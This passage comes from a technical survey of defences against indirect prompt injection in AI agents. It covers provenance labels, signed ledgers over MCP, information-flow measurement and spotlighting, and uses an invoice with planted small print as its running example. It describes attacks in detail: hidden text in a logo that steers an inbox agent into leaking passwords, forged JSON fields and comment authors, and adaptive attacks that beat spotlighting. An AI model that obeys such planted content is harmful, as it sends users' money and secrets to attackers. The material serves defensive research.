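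An isolated model may read untrusted text during the plan, but this never raises the label's trust level. Girrens and Wang give the example of a low-integrity email, whose summary is also low-integrity. Without this rule, summarizing a stranger's instruction could easily make it appear trusted. SPA also stores the label with each saved result, so an untrusted invoice saved on Monday would still be untrusted on Tuesday.

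The team tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo and on a version that they split into several requests:

| Test | Attack success rate without label checks | Attack success rate with label checks | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.4% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests | 0.3% | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

The 0.2% may be an overestimate, since it includes two runs in which SPA had rejected the plan before any tool ran.

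Planning before reading had already stopped all but four of the 949 attacks. The label checks stopped those four, but the agent then completed almost half as many tasks as before. These figures alone make the labels look not worth using, partly because the attacks in this test mostly tried to make the agent do something new, which a fixed plan prevents. A wrong account number in an invoice's text layer wouldn't change the plan, so only a check on the value would catch it. All four attacks that got past planning used banking task 12, where the legitimate work and the attack need the same permission. FIDES also blocked that task because the agent had to read a file first.

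SPA's separation of planning from reading follows CaMeL, a 2025 system from Debenedetti and colleagues. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, explains that one language model in CaMeL turns the user's request into a program, and a second model, which can't act, reads the untrusted content. The first model fixes the control flow, meaning which tools run and in what order. CaMeL protects the data flow by tagging each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checking the tags against each tool's policy. These tags can express more than a simple ranking of labels, but Girrens and Wang point out that the protection depends on somebody writing every tool's policy correctly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was far more secure on AgentDojo than defences that filter the tools or mark untrusted text in the prompt, with a fairly modest loss of completed tasks.

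### The invoice with one label and with several

An accounts agent needs more than two labels, because the firm may trust a regular supplier to state an amount but not to change the firm's records. Suppose the firm uses three labels, ordered firm $\sqsubseteq$ supplier $\sqsubseteq$ unknown, and sets a limit for each argument of its payment tool. The account number must be labelled "firm", which in practice means that it comes from the firm's own list of payees. The amount, due date and reference may be labelled "supplier". The decision to pay comes from the bookkeeper's request.

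Suppose also that the firm has good reason to think the table of charges came from the supplier, but doesn't know who added the small print. If the whole page has one label, it must be supplier $\sqcup$ unknown, which is "unknown". The two approaches then allow different steps:

| Step | One label for the page | A label for each region |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the invoice for the bookkeeper | Allowed | Allowed |
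| Search the firm's records for the invoice number | Allowed | Allowed |
| Enter the bill as due | Blocked | Allowed |
| Pay the printed total to the account on file | Blocked | Allowed |
| Pay the account in the small print | Blocked | Blocked |
| Replace the account on file with one from the page | Blocked | Blocked |

With one trust label for the whole document, the agent can read the post but can't do the bookkeeping. Separate labels for each region allow the two steps that make the agent useful.

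The separate limits for each argument already provide much of this protection, though. If the firm labeled the whole page "supplier", the agent could pay the printed total but still could not use the stranger's account number. The remaining danger would be small print that gave a different total. Region labels prevent that, because the new total would be labeled "unknown".

The weak point is the assumption that the table came from the supplier. Whoever added the small print to a paper invoice could have reprinted the table too. A layout that matches the supplier's earlier invoices is some evidence, but a forger can copy a layout. Comparing the total with a purchase order is better, but that is promotion, because it uses outside evidence to accept one value for one purpose. For many posted invoices, the accurate label for every region is "unknown", so labeling regions separately adds nothing.

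They are more useful when one image has several sources that software can identify. A screenshot might show the bookkeeper's own notes beside a stranger's email. Even then, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says the software has to match positions on the screen with the web page's structure or the operating system's record of its windows. Otherwise it has to treat the whole screen as untrusted.

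### What a converter must output for region labels

Region labels need structured output. For the invoice, an OCR tool might return this, with a separate program filling in the labels:

```
{"source": "scan-0412.png", "page": 1, "regions": [
  {"box": [180, 1450, 2290, 2610], "text": "...", "label": "supplier"},
  {"box": [212, 3290, 1870, 3308], "text": "...", "label": "unknown"}]}
```

FIDES could accept output in this form, since it allows a label on any part of a structured result.

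The converter must also keep the regions separate. If it merges a line of small print into the table, that line gets the supplier's label. *AgentKernel* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents, reports the same weakness in its labels for individual items in an agent's memory. An attacker can write content that blurs the boundary between sources, and the item then gets a more trusted label than it should. Using one label for a whole session avoids this error but makes the agent impractical to use. A cautious rule for a page would give text that straddles two regions the less trusted of their labels, and text that fits no region the least trusted label on the page.

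The software should also crop the regions first and convert them one at a time. If a vision-language model transcribes the whole page at once, the small print can affect how it reads the total, so the propagation rule makes every region "unknown". Giving the agent's model the page as an image causes the same problem, because the encoder mixes the regions. A caption can't have region labels, because the model writes one description from the entire photo.

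A transcript could use its diarization record in the same way, with the less trusted label applied wherever voices overlap. Even these labels may overstate trust, because Whisper's Python package by default uses the text from one segment of audio as context for the next, so a stranger's words can affect how it transcribes the clerk's. Strict labels would require clearing that context whenever the speaker changes.

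Once the labels exist, careless code can still drop them, as the hurried developer's code drops the boxes. A programming language with strict types can turn that mistake into an error before the program runs. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, had an agent write short programs that could add a reference to a bibliography only if its type was "trusted". Only the function that fetched references from an approved database could create that type, so the agent couldn't make one from ordinary text. An accounts agent could use the same method for payee accounts, with the firm's own records as the only source. The team reports that agents completed more AgentDojo tasks this way than with CaMeL. (Protecting a label from deliberate tampering, for example by signing it, is a separate problem.)

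### When everything becomes untrusted

These rules work well for converters because each conversion has a few known inputs. An agent's language model may read dozens of messages before it writes a line, and any of them could have affected that line. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes tracking labels through a language model as an open problem and says that, for now, software can only assume the output has the labels of all the inputs. After a few steps, nearly every value carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one value from another. This is why the ordinary planner completed only 37.5% of banking tasks, down from 98.8%.

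*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that treating everything derived from untrusted content as untrusted could block much of an agent's work. Loosening that rule is also risky. The paper notes that labels can get lost when a model paraphrases or combines its inputs.

A possible middle course is to find the few messages that matter for a response and regenerate it from only those. The new response can then have a better label, because the model didn't read the other messages. Costa and colleagues mention this method but didn't use it in FIDES. It wouldn't help when the invoice is one of the messages that matter.

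Another option is to ask a person to decide whenever the labels block something, but this works only if the questions are rare. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve about 93% of permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests mount up. On everyday office tasks, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that asked about anything it couldn't guarantee was safe, though FLOWSH's completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower.

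*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. None offered trust labels, although eight academic papers had proposed them. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was working. The team thinks labels don't match how people think about their data. That objection is fair when a bookkeeper has to label every attachment, but weaker when software labels all incoming post by default.

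### Measuring how much each input matters

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with measurements of how much each input affects an output. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *GIF*. Their method, Geometric Information Flow, slightly changes the numbers that represent a stretch of input text and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. If the probabilities hardly change, little information has flowed from that text to the output.

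In symbols, let $J$ describe how changes to the input text shift the model's internal state, $W$ how that state sets the scores of possible next tokens, and $F$ how sensitive the probabilities are to those scores. With $\tau$ as the size of the changes, the measure is

$$\text{GIF} = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det(I + \tau M), \qquad M = J^\top W^\top F W J.$$

In the team's main example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a high salary, and the agent obeys. The measure attributes 82 bits of flow into the recommendation to that instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. It can also show that text had no effect. When an agent wrote a public comment from private notes and left out a home address, the measure found no flow from the address, while an attention-based method still attributed 9% to it.

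The team produced a computer-checked proof that the measure doesn't undercount the true flow as the changes become very small. This is a real advance over guessing from attention, but the guarantee covers only tiny changes to one particular prompt. The bookkeeper wants to know whether the agent would have paid somebody else without the small print, and removing the small print is a large change.

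Štorek and colleagues tested the measure on records of agents at work, scoring each record by how many of the 50 most influential input tokens belonged to a planted instruction. On AgentDojo, a record of a successful attack outscored a record of a failed one about 91% of the time, compared with 84% for the attention-based method. With only the top five tokens, the figures were 75% and 56%. But the scoring used the benchmark's list of planted tokens, which no firm would have.

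The team gave the most influential passages to another language model, which decided whether to allow the action. This matched or beat giving that model the whole record, and on AgentDojo it used at most about a third as many tokens. However, the final decision then depends on a model that an attacker might fool, while FIDES and SPA leave that decision to ordinary code.

When the accounts agent pays a genuine invoice, the amount should depend heavily on the page, which is what the bookkeeper asked for. A forged total would produce the same strong flow from the page to the payment. GIF can show which words affected the payment, but the firm still needs a label that records who wrote them.

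### Tests on images and audio

None of the reported results for FIDES, SPA or GIF involve images or audio. Costa and colleagues and Girrens and Wang used AgentDojo's text tools, and Štorek and colleagues measured flow between text tokens. Applying these systems to OCR, transcripts and captions is therefore a reasonable extension of the rule, but no direct evidence supports it. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) reports a similar gap in NeuroTaint, another source-tracking system. NeuroTaint excludes attacks through media other than text and adds labels only when a tool returns text.

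The closest test applied CaMeL's design to screenshots. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an agent that operates a computer from a plan written in advance. The planner has no access to the screen. A separate vision model processes each screenshot and returns descriptions or the positions of buttons, and the plan contains branches for the possible results. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that had access to the screen while planning.

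A planted instruction on the screen couldn't add a step to the plan, but a false picture could still affect which of the existing steps the agent took. Many of the plans included closing a cookie notice, so the team put a fake notice inside an advertisement. In converting the picture to text, the vision model wrongly returned the fake notice's position, and the agent followed its plan as intended, clicking there and opening the attacker's site.

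Labels are supposed to catch this kind of error, but Foerster and colleagues left them out because a click has no fixed meaning. The same click can close a notice, delete a file or send a payment, depending on what is under the pointer. A strict integrity rule would also have blocked nearly everything, because almost every position the agent clicks comes from an untrusted screen.

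## Labelling text when it is decoded

A label that marks the invoice's text as untrusted helps only if it is still attached, and still correct, when the agent asks to pay. Keeping it that way is harder when several agents share the work, because an agent that has obeyed a planted instruction may drop the label or present a different one. *Agentic AI Defense*, by Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, proposes attaching a signed label as soon as a tool extracts text from an image, and keeping a second record that no agent can edit. The paper calls this decode-time provenance binding. Unlike FIDES, SPA and GIF, the system was tested on images.

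### Tools that connect through MCP

The system works inside the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, such as one that reads the text in an image or one that sends email. The agent's software sends the server a tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result. In July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

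The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't yet have a standard trust label. According to its Python reference, the optional annotations on a piece of content cover its intended audience and priority. A result can also include the server's name, but the server supplies that name itself, and the reference warns developers never to use it for security.

Tools have annotations too, including one that indicates whether a tool deals with outside sources. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog describes these as hints, which a dishonest server can falsify. GitHub and OpenAI had co-written a draft proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations, but the July announcement doesn't list it among the changes. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

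*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, lists unchecked trust between agents among the risks of systems built on MCP. Schwarz called this kind of trust "trust inheritance".

### A logo with hidden text

Yocam and colleagues start with an ordinary business email whose signature includes a company logo with text concealed in it. An email filter doesn't flag the file, because it is a valid image with no malware, and the recipient sees only a logo.

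The recipient's inbox agent is a group of agents. A worker agent passes the logo to a tool that extracts text from images, and the tool returns the hidden instruction. The worker sends this result to the coordinating agent, which can't distinguish it from any other intermediate result. If the coordinator follows the instruction, it may call a tool that sends out the recipient's passwords, even if the recipient hasn't clicked on anything.

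How realistic this is depends on the tool. OCR software and metadata readers can reveal some hidden text in normal use. Text hidden in pixel values needs a matching decoder, which an inbox agent would rarely have a reason to run. The team acknowledges this and includes such cases to test the defence against a stronger attacker.

The bookkeeper's invoice needs no hidden text, since its small print is visible on the page. But OCR is one of the tools the system covers, so the system would treat the invoice's text the same way as the logo's.

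### How the system labels and records a result

All tool calls pass through ordinary software that the team calls the MCP layer. Its operator lists the decode tools, such as OCR and metadata readers, in a set $\mathcal{D}$, and the tools that can take critical actions in a set $\mathcal{C}$.

Suppose tool $t$ returns some text $p$ after using a set of inputs $I$. An algorithm called MintBinding then does the following:

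1. It lists the inputs' identifiers, $\delta$. It gets these from its own records, so the agent can't leave one out.
2. It sets the trust label $\tau$:

$$\tau = \text{Untrusted} \iff t \in \mathcal{D} \ \text{ or } \ \tau_i = \text{Untrusted for some } i \in I.$$

3. It notes the origin $\pi$, which is the tool's name and whether the tool is a decoder.
4. It signs all of this with a secret key $k$:

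$$\sigma = \text{HMAC}_k(p \,\|\, t \,\|\, \tau \,\|\, \pi \,\|\, \delta).$$

5. It stores the record $(p, t, \tau, \pi, \delta, \sigma)$ in a ledger. If the label is Untrusted, it also adds the record's identifier to the taint set of the current context, which is the list of untrusted results that have entered one agent's working session.
6. It gives the agent the record's identifier, called a handle, to use in later calls.

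An HMAC is a short code computed from a message and a secret key. Changing one character of the message changes the code, and nobody without the key can compute the new one. The key stays inside the layer, so an agent that alters a label can't produce a matching code.

The formula for $\tau$ spreads labels the way the propagation rule in FIDES does, but it starts from the kind of tool, not the source of the data. It therefore marks the bookkeeper's own dictation as untrusted if the speech recognizer is on the decode list, and a stranger's plain-text email as trusted if the mail reader isn't. A firm would have to combine this method with source labels, and the team didn't test that combination.

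### What the layer checks before a critical action

When an agent asks to use a tool $g$, a second algorithm, EnforceCritical, decides whether to allow the call. If $g$ isn't in $\mathcal{C}$, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the layer looks up the handles in the call's arguments and follows their dependencies back through the ledger. Let $S$ be all the records it finds, $T_c$ the taint set of context $c$, and $P_c$ the items that someone has promoted. The layer allows the call only if

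$$\big(\forall \ell \in S:\ \sigma_\ell \text{ is valid},\ \delta_\ell \text{ is complete},\ \tau_\ell = \text{Trusted}\big) \ \text{ and } \ T_c \setminus P_c = \varnothing.$$

Every record the arguments depend on must have a valid signature, no missing dependencies and a trusted label. The context must also contain no untrusted result that still needs clearance.

The ledger for the accounts agent might look like this after four calls:

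| Record | What the tool did | Depends on | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Fetched the scanned invoice from the mailbox | Nothing | Trusted |
| r2 | Ran OCR on the scan | r1 | Untrusted |
| r3 | Summarized the OCR text | r2 | Untrusted |
| r4 | Fetched the firm's list of payees | Nothing | Trusted |

If the agent tries to pay an account number taken from r3, the layer follows the dependencies from r3 to r2 and blocks the payment. If the agent instead uses the account number in r4, that argument is fine, but the layer still blocks the payment because r2 and r3 are in the taint set.

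The taint set is necessary because a language model can use text it has read without passing a handle. It can write out an account number itself, or make a payment because of an instruction in the small print. Neither use of the text would show up in the dependencies of an argument.

This is safe but very restrictive. Once the agent has run OCR on one invoice, it can't pay any bill in that context without promotion, even if the firm's own records contain all the information it needs. Using a separate context for each invoice would help, as long as the layer keeps the contexts apart.

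### Why the system needs both a signature and a ledger

An agent can attach a validly signed record to the wrong request. Suppose a planted instruction has taken over the coordinating agent, which also holds a trusted, correctly signed record from a harmless call that read a configuration file. The agent can attach that record to a request to export secrets and leave out the decoded text that prompted the request. A check that examines only the attached record allows the call, because the signature is genuine and the label is trusted. In the team's test of this case, the full system blocked the export because the decoded text was still in the context's taint set.

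A ledger has the opposite weakness, because it works only where the layer can consult it. Suppose the firm's agent sends a result to a supplier's agent through an intermediary. The supplier's software can't read the firm's ledger, so without a signature it can't tell whether the intermediary changed "Untrusted" to "Trusted".

To show what each part contributes, the team removed one at a time and tried three attacks:

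| Part removed | Ordinary attack | Valid label from unrelated data | Forged label sent to another organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Labels on decoded text | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signature | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Ledger and taint set | Blocked | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Check before critical actions | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The signature and ledger rows are the useful ones, because the signature and the ledger each stop an attack that the other misses. The table leaves out a fourth attack, in which an intermediary sends another organization a valid label from unrelated data. The signature is genuine and the recipient has no ledger to check, so nothing in the design seems to stop this attack.

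One remedy would be for the signature to cover the label's intended use. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) sets out a format in which evidence passed between organizations includes its audience, its purpose, the action it supports and the preceding event. A label issued for reading a configuration file would then not match a request to export secrets. The recipient also marks missing or unverifiable events as gaps in the history.

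HMACs are also awkward between organizations because the same key creates and checks a label, so a supplier that could verify the firm's labels could also forge them. Yocam and colleagues suggest public-key signatures as an alternative. Two organizations that don't fully trust each other would need these signatures, because anyone can check a signed label but only the private key's owner can create one.

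Within one organization, the layer can pass taint along when agents exchange messages. In the team's test, one agent decoded an instruction and sent it through the layer to a second agent, and the layer then blocked the second agent's critical call. Labels survived up to ten honest relays. When a dishonest relay rewrote the text, changed the label or removed the signature, the check failed and the call didn't run.

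### The results on 24 payloads

The main test used a working MCP server and 24 hidden instructions, made by combining three ways of hiding text in an image with eight ways of wording or encoding it to get past text filters. An attack counted as successful if the agent called a critical tool.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 24 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 100% |
| Keyword scanner | 15 | 62.5% |
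| Pattern-matching scanner | 15 | 62.5% |
| Simple taint tracker | 0 | 0% |
| Decode-time provenance binding | 0 | 0% |

The taint tracker marked decoded text as untrusted but used no signatures and accepted whatever labels the agents presented. It did as well as the full system here because none of the agents falsified its labels and all of them belonged to one trust domain, meaning a set of systems under the same control. For a small firm that runs all its own agents, most of the benefit may come from simply marking OCR output as untrusted.

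Both scanners examined the text after the tool had decoded it, so the hiding method couldn't affect their scores. They missed five of the eight disguises. Each disguise appeared with all three hiding methods, so those five account for the 15 successes, and the test is closer to eight cases than 24. It confirms that simple text filters miss reworded instructions, but it doesn't show that hiding text in an image makes it harder to filter once a tool has extracted it.

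The two zeros follow almost directly from the design. The layer never checks the content of the decoded text, so it would block a thousand differently worded instructions just as it blocked 24. This is an advantage over a filter, but it also means the result mainly confirms that the code works.

The 100% figure is the least informative, and it isn't a reliable estimate of how often a current agent would follow the instructions in the logo. The agents ran on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the paper doesn't separate the model's choices from the pipeline's fixed steps. It leaves measuring how often hidden text corrupts the agent's summaries for later, because this "requires running the agent model". It also cites earlier attacks with hidden text in images that worked 24–32% of the time on commercial vision-language models.

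The system adds very little delay. Creating and checking a signature takes about 17 microseconds, or 0.16% of a typical 11-millisecond decode call. Following dependencies takes longer as the history grows, from about 10 microseconds for one step to 0.68 milliseconds for 100 steps and 6.6 milliseconds for 1,000. Even 6.6 milliseconds would be hard to notice next to the time a language model takes to write a reply.

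### Promoting an invoice number

A system that treats all OCR output as untrusted can't use an invoice number from a scan to make a payment, even when the user asks it to. The team solves this with promotion, in which a person or a policy the firm has set in advance authorizes the use of a particular value. The agent can't promote values itself. When a value is promoted, the layer relabels it as trusted and logs the decision with the original record, so an auditor can later find out who approved the value and where it came from.

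This raised the share of legitimate tasks completed from 67% to 100%, but there were only three tasks, so the whole increase comes from one payment that used a scanned invoice number. The test shows that promotion can unblock a task, but not how often a real accounts agent would need it. A firm that receives mostly scanned invoices might need it for nearly every payment.

A policy could handle many of these cases without asking the bookkeeper, for instance by promoting any invoice number that matches an open purchase order. A new account number would still need evidence from outside the scan. Otherwise, promotion would make the attacker's number trusted and give it a complete audit trail.

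Another problem is that the printed algorithm clears the taint set one tool result at a time, and the OCR result for an invoice includes the whole page. Clearing that result so that the agent can use the invoice number would also clear the small print. A later payment in the same context could then pass the taint check even if the small print had prompted it. The team reports that an attack from the same decoded source stayed blocked because the attacker couldn't invoke promotion, but doesn't say whether the attack came before or after the legitimate promotion. Limiting each promotion to one value and one call would be safer.

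### Decoders that nobody registered

The protection depends on a complete decode list. When the team left a decoder off the list, the layer labeled that decoder's output as trusted and the attack succeeded. When they put a harmless tool on the list, the layer blocked a legitimate call. They recommend keeping the list short and reviewing it whenever the firm adds a tool.

An accounts agent can easily acquire a decoder that nobody thinks of as one. A document reader might start running OCR on scanned pages after an update, or a phone system might start attaching transcripts to voicemails. Treating unknown tools as untrusted would be a better default, though it would block more legitimate work. Under MCP, a client should likewise assume that a tool without annotations deals with outside sources.

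The gap is larger when the agent's own model can read images. If the mail reader returns the scan as a picture and the model reads the small print directly, no decode tool runs, so the layer records no untrusted text. The firm would have to label the picture when it arrives.

Even a registered tool may use data other than the inputs in the ledger. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built an OCR tool that had a valid publisher's signature but secretly kept data from earlier calls. When the tool sent an invoice to the outside service it was allowed to use, it included a salary sheet from an earlier call. This happened in every trial, under all seven configurations of a Meta defence that controls where tools may send data.

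Aun and colleagues studied hidden memory as a source of leaks, but it also makes the list of inputs, $\delta$, unreliable. A tool that isn't a decoder could keep a stranger's text from one call and return it in the next, and the new record would list no untrusted input. If the second call belonged to a different context, the taint set wouldn't catch it either. To prevent leaks, they run each call in a temporary copy of the tool that starts without user data. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, and calls that needed a single copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

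### Text that leaves the recorded channel

The layer can track influence only through channels it controls. If an agent paraphrases a decoded instruction in the same context, the taint set still applies and the layer blocks any critical call. But if the agent writes the paraphrase in a shared to-do list that the layer doesn't monitor, another agent can read it later with no taint in its context, and the instruction looks like a colleague's note.

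The team acknowledges this limit and restricts its guarantee to contexts in which the layer handles every message and critical call. It suggests labelling an agent's output as untrusted once the agent's context is tainted, as FIDES does. This would cover paraphrases that pass through the layer, but wouldn't help with the to-do list unless the list kept the label.

Recent changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) make contexts harder to track. The July 2026 version removed the protocol's session identifier, and any request can now go to any copy of a server. The prototype keeps its ledger in memory and creates a new key for each server process, so a firm that runs several copies would need to share the ledger, manage the keys and find its own way to identify contexts. The MCP project suggests that servers keep track of state by giving the model a handle to pass back. This is convenient for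 ordinary data but unsafe for the taint set, because a hijacked agent could pass back the handle of a clean context. The software that runs the agent should supply the context's identity instead.

The system also protects only actions. A hidden instruction can still distort the summary the bookkeeper reads, and the bookkeeper might then make a bad payment by hand.

### A ledger with trust scores from a classifier

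Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI*, propose a provenance ledger with a very different idea of trust. Their system sends all text through a sanitizer that looks for planted instructions, and all images through one that runs OCR, reads the metadata and looks for signs of hidden content. Each piece of text $i$ gets a trust score

$$s_i = \text{TrustModel}(\text{PIClassifier}(e_i)),$$

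where $e_i$ is a list of numbers that represents the text and PIClassifier estimates whether it is a prompt injection. The ledger stores the score along with the source, the medium and the position of the text. The system removes or weakens low-scoring text before the main model reads it, and another agent checks the reply before any tool runs.

The ledger records the source, but the score in this formula depends only on how the text looks. The method is therefore closer to an injection filter that also records sources than to a trust label. A new account number in small print doesn't look like an attack, so it could get a high score. The ledger would then list the number as both from a scanned invoice and trustworthy. Yocam's system would label the same number untrusted because it came from OCR.

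One advantage of this design is that it can score individual text passages and image patches, while decode-time binding gives one label to a tool's whole result.

The paper's evidence is much weaker than its conclusions. Syed and colleagues report that the system detected 94% of injections, compared with 52% for keyword filtering, 61% for output filtering and 66% for safety training. They also report 96% accuracy on harmless tasks, compared with 94% for a single vision-language model. But they don't give the number of test cases, so the two-point gain on harmless tasks could easily be chance. They also don't name a dataset or describe the attacks, so readers can't repeat the test or tell which attacks the 94% covers.

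They also report that "trust leakage", the influence of low-trust content on the final answer, fell from 0.24 to 0.07. This measure would be flawed even in a large, well-documented test, because it counts only content that the classifier rates as low-trust. An attack that the classifier misses gets a high trust score and adds nothing to the measured leakage, so the system could score close to zero while following every instruction it failed to detect.

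It is also unclear which model produced the results, since the prototype could use either GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's API or an open model. Part of the defence restricts how much the model can attend to low-trust text, and the ledger traces influence using attention patterns or similar internal measurements. OpenAI's API doesn't let customers control attention or read these measurements, so those parts could have worked as described only with an open model.

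The paper lists "Multimodal Provable Safety" among the system's properties, on the grounds that the system sanitizes all text and images before any model reads them. The paper gives no proof, and a detector that misses 6% of injections can't guarantee safety. Yocam and colleagues at least state their assumptions, sketch a proof and release their code, so other researchers can check whether their guarantee holds and what its limits are.

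## Showing the model where its input came from

A ledger can block a payment, but it doesn't change how the model reads the invoice. Some researchers have therefore tried to make the source of each passage visible to the model, using marks in the prompt, source information inside the network, or training on conflicting instructions. These methods apply after the input has been converted to text, so they depend on the software having kept a record of where the text came from.

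### Delimiters and spotlighting

Delimiters are the simplest way to mark outside text. The developer puts special characters before and after the text and tells the model, in the system message, not to obey anything between them. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al., 2024) groups delimiters with two stronger methods under the name "spotlighting". Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a special character, so the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding rewrites the document in a scheme such as base64, which a capable model can decode as it reads.

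The team tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents, delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate. Datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, while GPT-4 still performed well.

Even in 2024, the team advised against plain delimiters, because an attacker who learned them could write them into the document. For datamarking, they suggested using a new random mark for each request. If the mark has $k$ characters chosen from a set of $N$, an attacker's chance of guessing it is $1/N^k$. With five characters from a set of 30, that is about one in 24 million.

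Later attackers didn't need to guess the mark. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google report, tested a version that inserts a special token every eight characters. The planted instruction told Gemini 2.0 to leak the user's passport number through a calendar entry. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| How the attack improved its wording | No defence | Spotlighting, attack tuned without it | Spotlighting, attack tuned against it |
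|---|---|---|---|
| One model wrote and another criticized | 96.8 | 18.0 | 82.4 |
| Random tokens added to a plain instruction | 98.6 | 13.0 | 64.8 |
| A branching tree of rewrites | 100.0 | 75.2 | 82.2 |

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on AgentDojo. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting, but an automated search for better attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human competitors found another 265 attacks that worked. The sandwich defence, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, also failed more than 95% of the time.

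One successful attack on the sandwich defence presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to finish before the user's task. Marking the source of text offers little protection against this, because a model can correctly attribute an instruction to a document and still treat it as necessary for the user's task. For example, a change of bank details on an invoice looks like a necessary step in paying it.

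The Google report also gives reason to doubt that the marks show the model where text came from. Its experiments suggest that the marks work mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, so they would probably work less well in Chinese or Japanese, where a single character can be a whole word.

Software can mark OCR text as easily as any other string, as long as it does so before joining the text to the bookkeeper's request. Neither study tested converted text, but some complications are likely. Datamarking leaves no mark between words that OCR has run together, and a mark in the middle of an account number could make the number harder to copy. In a transcript without speaker labels, the bookkeeper's words and a visitor's words get the same marks. If a caption has turned the sticker's request into a plain description, it contains no instruction for the model to ignore.

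### Text that sounds like the user

A passage's style can matter more than its label. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied the special tokens that mark a message as coming from the user or a tool. They put the same web text inside each role's tokens and trained a simple classifier to recognize the role from the model's internal state. Because only the tokens differed, the classifier could learn only how they affected that state.

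They then labelled real user messages as tool results. On four open models, the classifier gave a 76–88% probability that the text came from the user and no more than 20% that it came from a tool. The models' internal state depended more on the text's style than on its label.

This also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the team kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as the user's, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. Stating in plain text that the user had written the command helped the attacker.

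Transcripts look especially vulnerable. A stranger's spoken request and the bookkeeper's dictation both become conversational sentences, so a tool label may do little to help the model tell them apart.

A converter that rewords text could make it more or less persuasive. In another of the team's tests, text that imitated a model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% after another model rewrote the same argument in a different style. Captioning might weaken the sticker's request in the same way, or it might strengthen it, because a caption written by a language model may sound like the agent's own earlier output. The team didn't test captions, so both effects are guesses.

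### Forged records in tool results

Many tools return structured records with separate fields for details such as the sender and the message. These fields could show the model which words came from whom, but an attacker can imitate them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*.

Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, such as a sender's name that the mail system filled in, and $D_U$ the untrusted data, such as the body of the email. The attacker adds text $D_A$ to the untrusted part. The attack succeeds if

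$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T,\ D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A,\ D_U)),$$

which means that the model answers almost as if the attacker's text had been in the trusted part. The agent still does the job the user asked for, but with false information about who said what.

Escaping special characters preserves the boundaries between fields for ordinary software, but language models interpret those boundaries much more loosely. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forged JSON records succeeded 31.3–43.3% of the time even though the software had escaped the quotation marks. On GPT-5.2, imitations with the wrong punctuation worked about as well.

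The team also fooled the commercial coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A comment with a forged author made them run a stranger's command as if a project's maintainer had recommended it. The agents asked the user for approval first, but they repeated the false attribution when explaining why to run the command.

In the main test, GPT-5.2 performed AgentDojo tasks with tool results in JSON. Ordinary planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time, while forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time. A model can therefore resist almost all ordinary planted instructions and still misjudge who supplied a fact.

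| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in the field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting what each tool call may do (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from (CaMeL) | 0.0% | 36.5% |

Random codes add little overhead. The software puts an unpredictable code in each field name and tells the model to trust only fields that have it. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a set of transactions to total. "Pay whatever is due" is a similar task, so the agent could include a forged bill with the real ones even if the forged bill lacked the right code.

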